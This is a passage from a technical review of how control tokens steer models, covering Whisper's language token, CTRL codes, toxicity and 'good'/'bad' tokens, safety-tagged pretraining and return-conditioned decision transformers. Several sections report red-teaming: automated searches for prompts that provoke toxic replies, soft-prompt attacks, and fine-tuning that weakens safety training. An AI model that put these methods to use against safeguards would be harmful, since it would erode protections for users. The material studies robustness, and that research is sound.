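3. In the last 11 of the encoder's 32 layers, they replaced the part of each vector $h$ that lies in the subspace with the same part of B's average $c_B$:

$$h \leftarrow h - \text{proj}(h) + \text{proj}(c_B).$$

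The rest of each vector, which should carry most of the information about the sounds, stayed the same. They tested 2,345 recordings in 14 languages. Before the edit, A's token had an average probability of 0.963. The table gives the changes from the unedited model, with the last column showing a text language identifier's confidence that the transcript is in B:

| Edit | Probability of A's token | Probability of B's token | Transcript in B |
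|---|---|---|---|
| Toward B | −0.45 | +0.20 | +0.22 |
| Toward a third language | −0.45 | +0.01 | 0.00 |
| Toward the average of all 16 languages | −0.28 | +0.01 | 0.00 |
| Same-sized change in random directions | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Only the edit toward B made B more likely, so the effect isn't just damage to the encoder. Whisper predicted B's token for 28% of the recordings and wrote those transcripts in B. Some were translations, and others spelled the sounds of A in B's script.

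Yanuka and colleagues then made the same edit but supplied A's token themselves. The transcripts stayed in A, and the character error rate, averaged over all recordings, rose by only 0.02. Even if the whole rise came from the 28% that had switched to B when the model chose the token, the error rate for those recordings would have risen by only about 0.07. The token therefore overrode the encoder's estimate of the language almost completely.

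This is good evidence that a correct token can overcome a mistaken estimate. But the conflict was milder than that between a wrong token and ordinary speech, because the rest of the encoder's output still represented the sounds of A and so matched the token. The text didn't contradict the token either, since the decoder began with an empty transcript and then continued from the words it had already produced in A.

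The language token has a strong effect on Whisper, whereas translation models often ignore theirs. In training, the spoken language predicted the language of the transcript just as reliably as the token did, so Whisper could have learned to ignore the token. It may rely on the token because the token is easier to use. The token is a single symbol right before the text, while the decoder would have to work out the spoken language from many audio vectors. This explanation would fit the finding of Hermann and colleagues that networks rely more on the more available of two equally predictive cues, but nobody has tested it on Whisper.

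### Speech in two languages under one token

A strong token causes problems when the speaker changes language, because one token can't be right for the whole recording. Yanuka and colleagues tested this with 288 recordings of bilingual speakers reading sentences that switch language once, and with 300 clips that they made by joining speech in two languages. They compared the word error rate (the number of word errors divided by the number of words in the correct transcript) with the rate for the same speech without the second language:

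| | Bilingual speakers | Joined clips |
|---|---|---|
| One language at a time | 16.0% | 15.2% |
| Both languages together | 25.9% | 54.0% |
| Change for the part in the language Whisper picked | −1.0 points | +4.5 points |
| Change for the other part | +22.3 points | +74.1 points |

With the bilingual speakers, Whisper usually translated speech in the other language into the language of its token. In 218 of the 286 joined clips, it wrote nothing for the half in the other language. The encoder still assigned most of each half to the right language, so this information was available to the decoder.

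Earlier text can explain only some of these losses. If Whisper picks the language of the first half, its transcript of that half agrees with the language token, and both make it more likely to continue in that language. But errors rose in the first halves too, by 42 points compared with 36 in the second halves. When the model skips the first half, it hasn't written any text yet, so earlier text can't be the cause.

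This kind of failure can occur without a language token. Yanuka and colleagues also tested PhoneticXeus, a model that transcribes speech as individual sounds and receives no language information in training. When the bilingual speakers switched languages, it lost 79% of its accuracy on sounds found in only one of the two languages, and mostly replaced them with sounds from the other. A model can therefore settle on one language without a token, but Whisper's token makes the choice visible and lets the user correct it.

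### A Pashto token on Pashto speech

Rahman (2026), in *Benchmarking Multilingual Speech Models on Pashto*, set Whisper's language token to Pashto and its task token to "transcribe" for recordings of Pashto speech. Pashto uses the Arabic alphabet with extra letters of its own. Rahman counted a transcript as Pashto script if most of its characters were from the Arabic range and at least one was specific to Pashto. These are the results for 512 recordings of read sentences:

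| Model | Pashto script | Word error rate | Character error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper tiny | 0.0% | 297.0% | 337.7% |
| Whisper base | 0.0% | 118.2% | 142.7% |
| Whisper small | 0.0% | 100.6% | 49.3% |
| Whisper medium | 0.0% | 204.6% | 139.5% |
| Whisper large-v2 | 0.0% | 95.7% | 54.2% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 0.8% | 89.8% | 35.1% |
| Whisper large-v3-turbo | 0.2% | 91.8% | 40.8% |
| MMS-1B | 95.1% | 43.8% | 16.3% |
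| SeamlessM4T v2 | 97.1% | 44.0% | 21.4% |
| OmniASR | 93.8% | 48.0% | 18.1% |

An error rate can exceed 100% if the model adds many words that nobody said. The best Whisper model produced Pashto script for only four of the 512 recordings. The audio was in Pashto too, so contrary evidence did not cause the token to fail. Of the three kinds of failure in translation models, this most resembles the one where the tag is too weak to set the first word.

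The script test makes large-v3 look less responsive to the token than it may be. Its character error rate of 35.1% is much too low for transcripts in an unrelated language. In one of Rahman's examples, large-v3 wrote recognisable Pashto words but replaced Pashto letters with similar-sounding ones from the Arabic alphabet, such as an ordinary "t" in place of the Pashto "t" pronounced with the tongue curled back. This is closer to bad spelling than to a change of language. By contrast, Rahman's program couldn't assign 59.6% of Whisper medium's transcripts to any script, and many of those probably consisted of repeated or incoherent text.

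Scarce training data is a likely cause. *Fine-tuning Whisper for Pashto ASR* (2026) describes Pashto as having only a "minimal presence" in Whisper's training data. Radford and colleagues found that the amount of training data in a language strongly predicts Whisper's accuracy, with the word error rate halving for every 16-fold increase in data. At that rate, cutting the error rate from 80% to 20% takes 256 times as much data. They also had transcription data for only 75 languages, though the model has 99 language tokens. Some tokens may therefore have appeared in training only before English translations, never before text in their own language, and setting such a token can't make the model write a language that was barely in its training data.

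A fine-tuning result supports this explanation. Rahman tested a version of Whisper base fine-tuned on more Pashto speech, again with the Pashto token. The word error rate on the same recordings fell from 118.2% to 59.0%, and the model now used Pashto letters. So even a small Whisper model can learn to write Pashto. But a model trained only on Pashto can learn to write it regardless of the token, so the improvement doesn't prove that the token had a stronger effect on the model after fine-tuning.

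The prefix may also contribute. Most Pashto letters also occur in Arabic, Dari or Urdu, so the first few words of a transcript can look like one of those languages, and the model may continue in that language. Supplying the first few words in correct Pashto spelling would show how much this matters. Conditioning on earlier words can't be a general obstacle, because SeamlessM4T does it too and produced Pashto script 97.1% of the time.

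Whisper can also write in the wrong script because it chose the wrong language token. When Yanuka and colleagues let it choose the token for recordings that mixed Hindi with another language, it sometimes chose Urdu, which sounds much like Hindi but has a different script. A transcript in Urdu script then follows the token, so setting the right token may be enough to fix the mistake, though it wasn't enough for Pashto.

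### Earlier text in another language

There seems to be no published test that gives Whisper a transcript beginning in the wrong language and measures which language comes next. The model already allows such a test. The paper *Whisper* (2026) explains that a user can supply the first words of the transcript, as well as a text prompt that replaces the previous segment. The wrong language shouldn't be English, because English text often follows other language tokens in the translation data. Spanish words after a French token would be a clearer conflict.

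The nearest experiment is in *Do Prompts Really Prompt?*, which used text prompts in the position before the language token. The researchers wrote ten prompt templates, such as "This utterance is about sports", translated them into Mandarin and used both versions on speech in each language. They measured these average word error rates for Whisper large-v3:

| Speech | No prompt | Prompt in the same language | Prompt in the other language |
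|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin conversations | 12.2% | 15.6% | 13.2% |
| English conversations | 22.6% | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| English from varied sources | 4.3% | 5.5% | 7.8% |

English prompts did less harm to Mandarin transcripts than Mandarin prompts did. The researchers suggest that this is because Whisper trained mostly on English.

They didn't count transcripts in the wrong language, but the error rates suggest there were few. A transcript entirely in the wrong language would have an error rate of about 100%. If the prompts didn't improve any other transcripts, such transcripts could account for at most about 1% of the Mandarin speech, 7% of the English conversations and 4% of the other English speech. The true shares are probably lower, since prompts in the same language also increased errors.

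This is only weak evidence that the token can withstand contradictory text, because Whisper makes little use of prompts in general. In *PROFASR-BENCH* (2025), even prompting Whisper small with the correct transcript barely changed its word error rate of 10.0%, and a deliberately misleading prompt about the wrong subject didn't reliably raise it. *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026) reviews several studies with similar results, but also one on air traffic control in which prompts roughly halved the error rates of two Whisper models.

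The words of the current transcript should matter much more than such a prompt. They come after the language token, and the decoder needs them to track how much of the audio it has already transcribed. They were also always present in Whisper's training, whereas text from the previous segment was included only half the time.

A prompt can still influence choices that the language token doesn't specify. For example, Whisper has one token for Mandarin, which can be written in Traditional or Simplified characters. A prompt in Traditional characters can make the model use them in its transcript.

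## Toxicity and quality tokens against a contrary prompt

Control tokens can also specify the tone, style or quality of a text. The language models that use them usually continue a text, with no separate source sentence or recording. The user's prompt takes the same place as the model's own earlier words, so it acts as a prefix written by someone else. Putting an insult after a "non-toxic" token is therefore a forced-prefix test, which is mostly missing for translation.

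### Control codes for source and style

*CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) introduced a 1.63-billion-parameter model that starts every text from a control code. Most codes name a source, such as Wikipedia, product reviews or a particular Reddit forum. The researchers cut 140 GB of text into sequences of 256 or 512 tokens, put its source's code at the front of each sequence, and trained the model to predict every token from the code and the preceding text.

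The codes steer the model after a neutral prompt. Given the prompt "A knife", the model wrote a violent story with the code for a horror forum and a favourable product review with the code for reviews.

Keskar and colleagues also combined the code for a politics forum with a title in French, a pairing they did not find in the training data. The model continued in French, but wrote about politics in the format of a Reddit post. The forum's training posts were apparently in English, so the prompt overrode the code's association with that language. But the code was never meant to set the language, so this result doesn't show what happens when a prompt contradicts what a code is meant to control.

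Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, tested that case with CTRL's codes for positive and negative reviews. They sorted prompts from web text by how GPT-2, an ordinary language model, continued them. After "negative" prompts, for example, practically none of its continuations were positive. They then used a classifier to measure the share of CTRL's continuations that were positive:

| Code | Positive prompts | Neutral prompts | Negative prompts |
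|---|---|---|---|
| Positive review | – | 61.8% | 18.9% |
| Negative review | 79.1% | 37.6% | – |

After a neutral prompt, switching the code changes the log-odds of positive text by about 1.0. Replacing the neutral prompt with a contrary one changes them by 1.8 to 1.9, nearly twice as much.

These prompts were designed to be hard to overcome. Even a version of GPT-2 trained only on positive film reviews continued the negative prompts positively just 43.8% of the time. The codes were also at a disadvantage because they pull the text towards reviews, as *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020) points out. Most web text isn't a review, so many prompts probably contradicted the code's subject as well as its tone.

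### A non-toxic token after a toxic prompt

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) took 100,000 sentences from the web, cut each in half and used the first half as a prompt. A commercial classifier estimated how likely readers were to find a text rude or disrespectful, and prompts that scored at least 0.5 counted as toxic. Each model wrote 25 continuations of every prompt. The expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among the 25, averaged over prompts.

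To teach GPT-2 a non-toxic token, they put a "toxic" or "non-toxic" token in front of documents in a random sample of about 150,000 and trained the model on them for three epochs. They then placed the non-toxic token before each prompt. For comparison, they trained another copy without tokens on about 150,000 of the least toxic documents. The table gives the expected maximum toxicity:

| Model | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
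|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| GPT-2 with the non-toxic token | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 trained on non-toxic text | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.57 |

The control token lowered toxicity by only 0.02, while switching from non-toxic to toxic prompts raised it by 0.24. After a toxic prompt, the chance of at least one toxic continuation fell from 88% to 84% with the token, and to 59% with training on non-toxic text.

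The token had just as little effect without any prompt, so this result doesn't show that toxic prompts overrode it. More likely, the token carried very little information. Only about 2% of the documents in this corpus score 0.5 or more for toxicity. If that was the threshold for the tokens, about 98% of the training documents had the non-toxic token, so it meant little more than "ordinary web text". The comparison model was trained on only the least toxic 2% of documents, so its advantage may come from stricter selection and not from the lack of a token.

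Gehman and colleagues also ran CTRL on the same prompts under two codes, one for general web text and one for Wikipedia, so only the code differed. Without a prompt, the Wikipedia code clearly lowered toxicity. After toxic prompts, the chance of at least one toxic continuation was 82% with the Wikipedia code and 85% with the web code. After non-toxic prompts, it was 44% and 50%. The code therefore had little effect after a prompt of about a dozen tokens. The non-toxic prompts also came from web pages, so they too may have contradicted the Wikipedia code.

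### Good and bad tokens throughout training

A more informative token can work much better. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens. They used a classifier to score every sentence for toxicity, then put a "good" token before sentences with very low scores, apparently below about 0.0006, and a "bad" token before the rest. To generate text, they started the model with the good token.

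They compared this with ordinary training and four other methods:

- **Filtering** removes documents with a high average toxicity.
- **Unlikelihood training** uses the ordinary loss on acceptable sentences and the unlikelihood penalty on every token of toxic ones.
- **Reward-weighted regression** gives less toxic sentences more weight in training.
- **Advantage-weighted regression** does the same, but weights each token by how much better the sentence scored than the model expected.

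Without a prompt, the average toxicity of the output was 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 after training with good and bad tokens, the lowest of any method.

The researchers then searched for prompts that would provoke toxic replies. Over ten rounds, another language model wrote new prompts modelled on the most successful earlier ones. When they tested the model with tokens, they put the good token before the prompt and prevented the model from writing the bad token in its reply. The table gives the average toxicity of replies to the worst prompt they printed for three of the methods. The last column is the average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, after further training on each task:

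| Training method | Toxicity after the worst prompt | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.96 | 72.1 |
| Good and bad tokens | 0.16 | 71.4 |
| Filtering | – | 71.0 |
| Unlikelihood | 0.008 | 68.8 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | – | 66.0 |
| Reward-weighted regression | – | 58.2 |

The token model was far more robust to hostile prompts than the ordinary one, and only slightly less capable. But the worst prompt still made its output about 145 times as toxic as with no prompt, and the average toxicity of replies was still rising after ten rounds. The researchers ran a separate search against each model, so the worst prompts differ. On Gehman and colleagues' fixed set of difficult prompts, the unlikelihood model was again unusually robust.

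Several differences could explain why these tokens worked better than the earlier non-toxic token. The good token had a stricter threshold, it applied to single sentences, and the model trained with it from the start. Korbak and colleagues tested the effect of training from the start by adding the tokens only for the last half or last tenth of training, and toxicity fell much less than when the tokens were there throughout.

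### Why unlikelihood training resisted toxic prompts better

A model trained with good and bad tokens learns to write toxic text after the bad token. A toxic prompt after the good token is off-distribution, because toxic sentences in training nearly always followed the bad token. The good token favors mild text while the prompt favors more abuse, much like the conflict between a German tag and an English prefix in a translation model.

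Unlikelihood training involves no such choice. Its penalty applies at every position in a toxic sentence, even where the preceding words are already toxic. The model therefore trains on the kind of prefix that a hostile prompt supplies, and learns not to continue it as the original writer did.

The unlikelihood penalty also makes ordinary words less likely, because toxic sentences consist mostly of them. This may be why the unlikelihood model was very inaccurate at predicting the last word of a passage, while the model with tokens was slightly more accurate than the ordinary model. The damage could also explain some of the unlikelihood model's apparent robustness, since incoherent replies to an insult would get a low toxicity score.

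Unlikelihood training was not more robust in general. When Korbak and colleagues trained models to avoid revealing personal information, the unlikelihood model was the easiest to prompt into revealing it, and the model trained with control tokens was among the hardest.

### Changes of tone in ordinary text

A contrary prefix is probably less unusual for tone than for language. Translation data contains almost no sentences that start in English and continue in German, but a news article may quote an insult and then condemn it. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) found 455 sentences in Gehman and colleagues' data with a first half that scored above 0.875 for toxicity and a second half that scored below 0.05. The researchers used these sentences to train models to continue toxic text with non-toxic text. The translation experiments had no such correct examples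 of recovery.

Such turns are less common on the web than this dataset suggests. Gehman and colleagues drew equal numbers of sentences from four toxicity ranges, and one toxic half can be enough to put a sentence in a high range. The toxicity of the two halves is slightly negatively correlated ($r=-0.08$), possibly because of this selection. *GLaM* (2021) reports that the toxicity of its model's continuations closely followed that of the prompts. This may be because the model relies too much on its prompt, or because text on the web keeps its tone more often than these selected sentences do.

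Whether these turns strengthen a token depends on how much text the token covers. Korbak and colleagues labelled each sentence separately, so in their data some mild sentences with a good token follow toxic ones. There the token conflicts with the earlier text, and training can determine how much weight to give each, which was impossible in the toy model. But within a single sentence, the token and the preceding words almost always agree. A model trained this way should therefore change tone more readily at the start of a sentence than in the middle of one.

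The worst prompts for each model fit this prediction. The ordinary model's were complete insults that ended in an exclamation mark, while those for the model with tokens were unfinished, such as "You're so stupid, you". After a complete insult, the model with tokens could start a new sentence. It could not write the bad token there, so it may have written the good token and continued mildly.

This is weak evidence because only three prompts are printed for each model. A better test would use the same insults in complete and unfinished form, and put the good token either before or after the complete ones. If the explanation is right, the token should work much better after a complete insult than before it, because that matches the order used in training.

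Toxicity is also a matter of degree, which makes failures harder to define. A German sentence is wrong if the request was for French, but a reply to an insult can be less toxic than the insult without being polite. Two tokens can't express such degrees because all text on one side of the threshold gets the same token. *Quark* (2022) allows any number of reward tokens, and some decision-making models condition on a number.

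The measurements are also less certain. Gehman and colleagues judged 100 of GPT-2's texts themselves and agreed with the toxicity classifier on only 80% of them.

### Tagged pretraining in 2025 and 2026

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used a tag to warn of harmful text rather than to request a kind of text. While training a 1.7-billion-parameter model, they inserted a "potentially unsafe" tag at random positions in harmful passages, at a rate of 5% of the passage's length, and never in safe text. During generation, the program checks how likely the tag is to follow each candidate continuation. It discards the half of the candidates most likely to be followed by the tag, then keeps the continuations the model finds most probable among the rest.

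The user never supplies this tag, so a prompt can't contradict it in the usual sense. A harmful prompt may make the tag likely after every candidate, but the program can still discard the worst half. Like the search that used a language identifier, the program can only choose among continuations that are already likely under the model.

To test models before any chat training, the researchers rewrote harmful requests as openings for the model to complete. The ordinary model produced harmful completions 44% of the time, and the safety-trained model did so 11% of the time. But the safety training also included rewritten harmful text, examples of refusals and moral lessons.

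An experiment on chat versions of the models shows the tag's contribution more clearly. After further training on mathematics problems, which tends to weaken safety training, the ordinary model complied with 38.8% of harmful requests. The changes to the training text reduced this to 20.0%, and tagging during pretraining reduced it to about 8%. Adding the tag only in later fine-tuning gave about 30%. The changes to the text barely changed the average score on general benchmarks (42.9% against 42.8%), but Maini and colleagues give no such score for the tagged model.

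Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, address the conflict between control signal and context more directly. They start from the observation that an ordinary language model has to infer what kind of text it is continuing. Its prediction for the next token is an average over the possible kinds $s$, such as Wikipedia or Reddit, weighted by how probable each kind is given the text so far:

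$$P(y_t \mid y_{<t}) = \sum_s P(s \mid y_{<t})\,P(y_t \mid s, y_{<t}).$$

Whoever writes the context therefore controls the model's estimate of $s$, and a few Reddit-style sentences can change the text that follows. A model given $s$ as an input doesn't have to estimate it.

This argument is insufficient because the last factor still depends on the context. As in the toy model, the context can override an input signal if the two always agree in training.

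The training method of Castillo and colleagues goes further than the argument:

1. They cut documents into segments and describe each one with features from a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that other researchers used to find a feature for Chinese in chat models. Their larger model, with 3 billion parameters, uses a vocabulary of 844 such descriptions.
2. They splice segments so that the earlier text is less useful for predicting what comes next.
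3. A separate encoder processes the features of each segment, including some that should be absent. The decoder can read the result, but the text can't change it.
4. The model learns to predict each segment from the earlier text and these features.

Splicing probably matters most for contrary prefixes, because it should produce more examples in which the earlier text suggests one continuation, the features specify another, and the correct next words follow the features. The unlikelihood penalty on mismatched language tags does not give the model any such correct continuation to learn from.

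The researchers attacked the finished model with prompts optimised to counteract the requested features, and with "soft prompts", which are optimised vectors used in place of words. The model kept to the requested features much better than comparable open models steered with instructions or by changing internal activations. A 400-million-parameter version also did better than a decoder-only model of the same size with a matched training recipe, so differences in size probably don't explain the advantage.

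This is the strongest evidence here that a control signal can still steer a model when the context contradicts it, though the signal is a set of features rather than a single token. The separate encoder and the repetition of the signal for every segment may contribute as much as splicing does. A researcher could measure the effect of splicing alone by training two ordinary models with good and bad tokens, one on spliced text and one on intact documents, and giving both the same toxic prompts.

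## Target-return tokens in decision-making models

Some models that play games or control robots also use control tokens. The token is a number that specifies how much reward the model should still collect, and the model outputs a series of actions. Poor play so far can contradict a high number, much as English words contradict a German tag. However, the reward can also depend on luck, unlike the language of a sentence.

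### Requesting a score

In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a transformer, the kind of network used for language models, on recorded games. Each step of a recording becomes three tokens: a return-to-go, a state and an action, in that order. The state is what the player observes, such as the screen. The return-to-go is the sum of all rewards from that step to the end, which is known because the recording is complete. The model learns to predict each action from the preceding tokens.

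When the model is used, the future rewards are unknown, so the user sets the first return token, say to 90 points. After each of the model's actions, the program subtracts the resulting reward from the token, so a reward of 5 makes the next return token 85. The model's input includes only the most recent steps, usually 20 to 50.

Requested and achieved returns were highly correlated on every task, and nearly equal in Pong and for two simulated walking robots. Chen and colleagues report that requesting a higher return than any in the data sometimes worked too, as in the submarine game Seaquest.

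Their benchmark scores are less impressive for such requests. The table compares the model with the same network trained without return tokens, on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is a professional player:

| Game | Request, relative to the best recorded return | With return tokens | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | about equal | 267.5 | 138.9 |
| Pong | about equal | 106.1 | 85.2 |
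| Seaquest | about 5 times as high | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Qbert | about 5 times as high | 15.4 | 17.3 |

Scores varied a lot between the three training runs, especially in Breakout. The token made little difference when the requested return was far above the returns in the data.

### A high request after a poor start

In training, the return token always equals the reward that follows, so it never conflicts with the rest of the recording. The earlier moves also help predict the outcome, because the recorded players differ in skill and a player who does badly in the first half of a game often does badly in the second.

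Suppose a game has ten moves worth up to 1 point each, and the user requests 8 points. After four moves the model has only 2, so the token drops to 6 and each of the six remaining moves must score a full point. If no recorded player recovered from such a start, the training data can't determine whether the model should give more weight to the history, which suggests more poor play, or to the token, which suggests perfect play. The toy model of redundant cues has the same ambiguity. After one more miss, the request becomes impossible. A language tag doesn't become impossible to satisfy in this way, since a German word can come after any prefix.

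The history generally helps the model play better. When Chen and colleagues gave the model only the current step, its score fell from 267.5 to 73.9 in Breakout and from 106.1 to 2.5 in Pong. They suggest that the history helps the model identify which player's behaviour it is continuing. But a history of weak play may then lead the model to keep playing weakly.

*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment close to this case, in which a point had to move around a wall to a goal. Some recordings began at the test's starting position and went up past the turn that led to the goal. Others began on the left and reached the goal. To succeed, the model had to combine the first half of the first route with the second half of the second.

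The Decision Transformer continued to the top of the board, as the recordings from that starting position did. RvS, a simpler model that receives only the current state and a return token, did almost as well as the best methods. This is good evidence that a history can override a return token, although the task was small and artificial.

However, RvS succeeded partly by luck. When the researchers added recordings in which the agent turned right at the start, RvS failed too. In the earlier test, it had apparently followed the most common behaviour until it reached a state from which the recordings led to the goal.

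A Decision Transformer can sometimes join parts of different recordings. Chen and colleagues trained one on random walks through a small graph, and 15.8% of the paths it generated combined pieces of different walks. In that test, the model also generated its own return tokens, with a built-in bias toward high ones.

Discarding the history is a possible remedy in games where the current state contains everything that matters, but a text model needs its prefix.

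### When the model ignores the token

The Decision Transformer can fail to achieve the return requested of it, even when that return is within the range of its data. *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (Tanaka, Abe and colleagues, 2024) tested seven evenly spaced target returns on each of 12 datasets of simulated robots. It rescaled returns so that the lowest target was 0 and the highest was 100, then averaged the absolute difference between requested and achieved returns.

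A model that ignored the requested return and always scored 50 would have an average error of 28.6. The Decision Transformer's errors ranged from 7.2 to 37.3, so it followed requests well on some datasets but did worse than that model would on two. On one dataset of a four-legged robot, it kept collecting reward long after reaching the requested return, so its return token fell steadily to far below zero whatever the request.

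Tanaka and colleagues found that the first layer gave the return tokens little attention. To fix this, they made the model process the return tokens separately, then use the current one to scale and shift the vector of every state and action. They also added an attention step that uses only return tokens. The error fell from 19.5 to 10.8 on average over the 12 datasets, and from 23.2 to 3.5 on the four-legged robot's dataset.

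Removing the scaling and shifting did more harm than removing the extra attention on all four datasets where both were tested. This resembles the success in translation of LCS, which adds the language tag to every source word in the upper encoder layers. In a related approach, *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (2026) argues that only the latest return token carries information about the future, and keeps the older ones out of the input.

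On one dataset, the remedy reduced the error only from 36.9 to 36.3. A single player of moderate skill had produced all the recordings in that dataset, so they may have contained few differences in behaviour for the token to select.

A model can also seem robust to unrealistic target returns because it ignores the return token. In *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022) requested returns higher than any in the data. On a dataset of mostly poor play, RvS's score dropped sharply, while the Decision Transformer's held steady. They then merged each return with its state into one token, so that the Decision Transformer could no longer attend to the state alone. With this change, its score depended strongly on the requested return and also dropped when that return exceeded those in the data.

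One proposed remedy for RvS trains the model with deliberately false tokens. It raises the return tokens on the best 5% of recordings to at least the highest return in the data, and trains the model to still choose the recorded actions. Combined with more frequent training on good recordings, this raised the average score from 64.6 to 76.5, where 100 is expert performance. Nearly two-thirds of the gain came from two of the nine datasets.

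Unlikelihood training also uses false tokens, but it lowers the probability of the recorded output, whereas this method raises it. The difference makes sense because returns have an order, so the best recorded play is a reasonable response to a request for an impossibly high return. Languages have no such order, so English text is not a reasonable response to a request for German, however well written it is.

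### Conditions for achieving the requested return

Brandfonbrener and colleagues worked out when a model achieves the return that the user requests. They assume it has learned the probabilities in the data exactly. A game has $H$ steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. The conditioning function $f(s)$ gives the return requested in state $s$, and $J$ is the average return achieved. There are three conditions:

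- **Coverage.** From every starting state, the recorded players achieved exactly the requested return with a probability of at least $\alpha$.
- **Near-determinism.** In any state, an action leads to its usual reward and next state, except with a probability of at most $\epsilon$.
- **Consistency.** The request falls by the reward received, so $f(s') = f(s) - r$.

The average shortfall then has an upper bound:

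$$\mathbb{E}[f(s_1)] - J \le \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2.$$

For a ten-step game and a request of 8 points, this gives:

| Coverage α | Randomness ε | Bound on the shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.0001 | 0.22 |
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 10.02 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 22 |

Without randomness, the model achieves the requested return exactly, because actions that scored 8 points once always will. In the second row, it averages at least 7.78 points. The last two bounds exceed the 10 points available, so they guarantee nothing. Low coverage matters because a few lucky games can make up a large share of the games with a rare return. Long games have more steps at which something can go wrong and more reward to lose, which is why the bound includes $H^2$.

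Subtracting the points already collected keeps the total target constant. If the model has collected 3 of the 8 points, the next target must be 5. Leaving it at 8 would raise the total target to 11.

This theorem requires the data to cover the requested return only at the start, because an ideal model in a predictable game rarely leaves the successful paths in the data. A second theorem, for models that have learned imperfectly, requires that coverage in every state. The data may lack examples of a high return after a poor start. Exposure bias has the same structure, since a translation model that made no errors would never have to continue a prefix in the wrong language.

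Coverage can be extremely low even in a simple game without randomness. In one example with $H$ steps, a model needs on the order of $10^{H/2}$ recorded games to learn to prefer the better first action, or about ten billion games when $H = 20$.

These conditions apply to text quite directly. Adding a chosen word to a sentence always has the same result, so $\epsilon$ is zero and the guarantee depends on coverage, $\alpha$. If a third of the translations from English in the training data are German, then $\alpha$ for a German tag on an English source is about one third. For the same tag on a French source in English-centric data, $\alpha$ is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing.

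### Lucky gambles in the data

In a random environment, the token can work exactly as trained and still produce the wrong result. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) illustrates this with a choice between a safe action and two gambles. The recorded players chose each option a third of the time. The safe action always returns 1. One gamble returns 1 half the time and an average of −6 otherwise, so its overall average is −2.5. The other gamble never returns exactly 1.

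Suppose the user requests a return of 1. The share of the first gamble among the recorded games with that return is

$$\frac{\frac13\cdot\frac12}{\frac13\cdot\frac12+\frac13\cdot 1}=\frac13.$$

Among the training games with a return token of 1, two-thirds are safe actions and one-third are gambles. A perfectly trained model given this token copies these proportions. It gambles because these games include only the gambles that won. A safe action returns 1 and a gamble returns −2.5 on average, so the model's average return is $\frac23\cdot 1+\frac13\cdot(-2.5)\approx-0.17$.

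A return-conditioned model trained on five million recorded steps of a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048 did no better than one trained on 5% of those steps. Paster and colleagues prove that a model can reliably achieve a target only if knowing the target gives no extra information about how the environment will respond to the model's actions.

Their remedy, ESPER, removes luck from the return tokens:

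1. A network sorts the recorded games into groups. Training favours groups that help predict the player's actions and penalises those that help predict the environment's response.
2. A second network estimates the average return of each group.
3. The decision-making model trains with these averages as its return tokens.

In the example, the groups correspond to actions. The gamble gets a token of −2.5 even when it wins, so a request of 1 selects only the safe action. ESPER raised the best average return in this game from −0.02 to 1.0, and the success rate in 2048 from 57% to 81%. CQL, a conventional method that estimates the value of each action, achieved 1.0 in this game and 70% in 2048. But ESPER needs a fairly good model of the environment, and its results can depend on the training settings. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) also conditions only on what the player controls, but still can't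 combine parts of different recordings.

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) traces such failures to a mismatch between the request and the measure of success. In the gamble, the model is asked for a return of exactly 1, but the researchers measure its average return. When the request and the measure match, conditioning on success improves on the recorded behaviour, though sometimes too cautiously.

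An example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues fits this account. In it, one action wins 99% of the time but players chose it in only 1% of games, while the other wins 1% of the time and players chose it in 99% of games. Each action therefore accounts for half of the recorded wins, so a model asked to win picks each half the time. It wins 50% of its games, far more than the players' 2% but well short of the 99% it would win by always choosing the first action.

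Language tags avoid this problem because a sentence's language depends on its words, not on luck. Quality tokens may have a mild version of it. If a classifier mislabels some toxic sentences as harmless, a "good" token will also make similar sentences more likely.

### Rating single actions and practising recovery

Another solution is to change what the token measures. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence that acts on camera images and written commands. Its token indicates whether an action was better than expected at that moment, regardless of how well the whole attempt went.

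A second network estimates how many steps remain. Suppose a robot has botched a fold and needs an estimated 60 more steps. Ten steps later, the estimate is 40. If each step counts as −1, the first of these ten actions has an advantage of $-10 + (-40) - (-60) = 10$, so it can get a positive token even though the attempt is slow. Positive tokens therefore also occur after poor starts, where high total returns are rare. Sentence-level quality tokens have the same benefit, since a "good" token can follow a toxic sentence.

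The developers can also strengthen the token. If $\pi(a)$ is an action's probability without the token and $\pi(a\mid I)$ its probability with a positive one, the model chooses actions in proportion to

$$\pi(a)\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid I)}{\pi(a)}\right)^{\beta}.$$

Suppose there are two possible actions, and the token raises the probability of the better one from 0.5 to 0.8. Setting $\beta=2$ raises it to 0.94. But if the token has no effect in some situation, the ratio is 1 and no value of $\beta$ helps. Language-contrastive decoding has the same weakness once the prefix determines the language.

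The full method more than doubled the robot's output per hour on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved its failure rate. The robot also made espresso drinks for 13 hours without a break. Because the method includes new experience and human corrections of the robot's mistakes as well as the token, these results don't show how much the token contributed.

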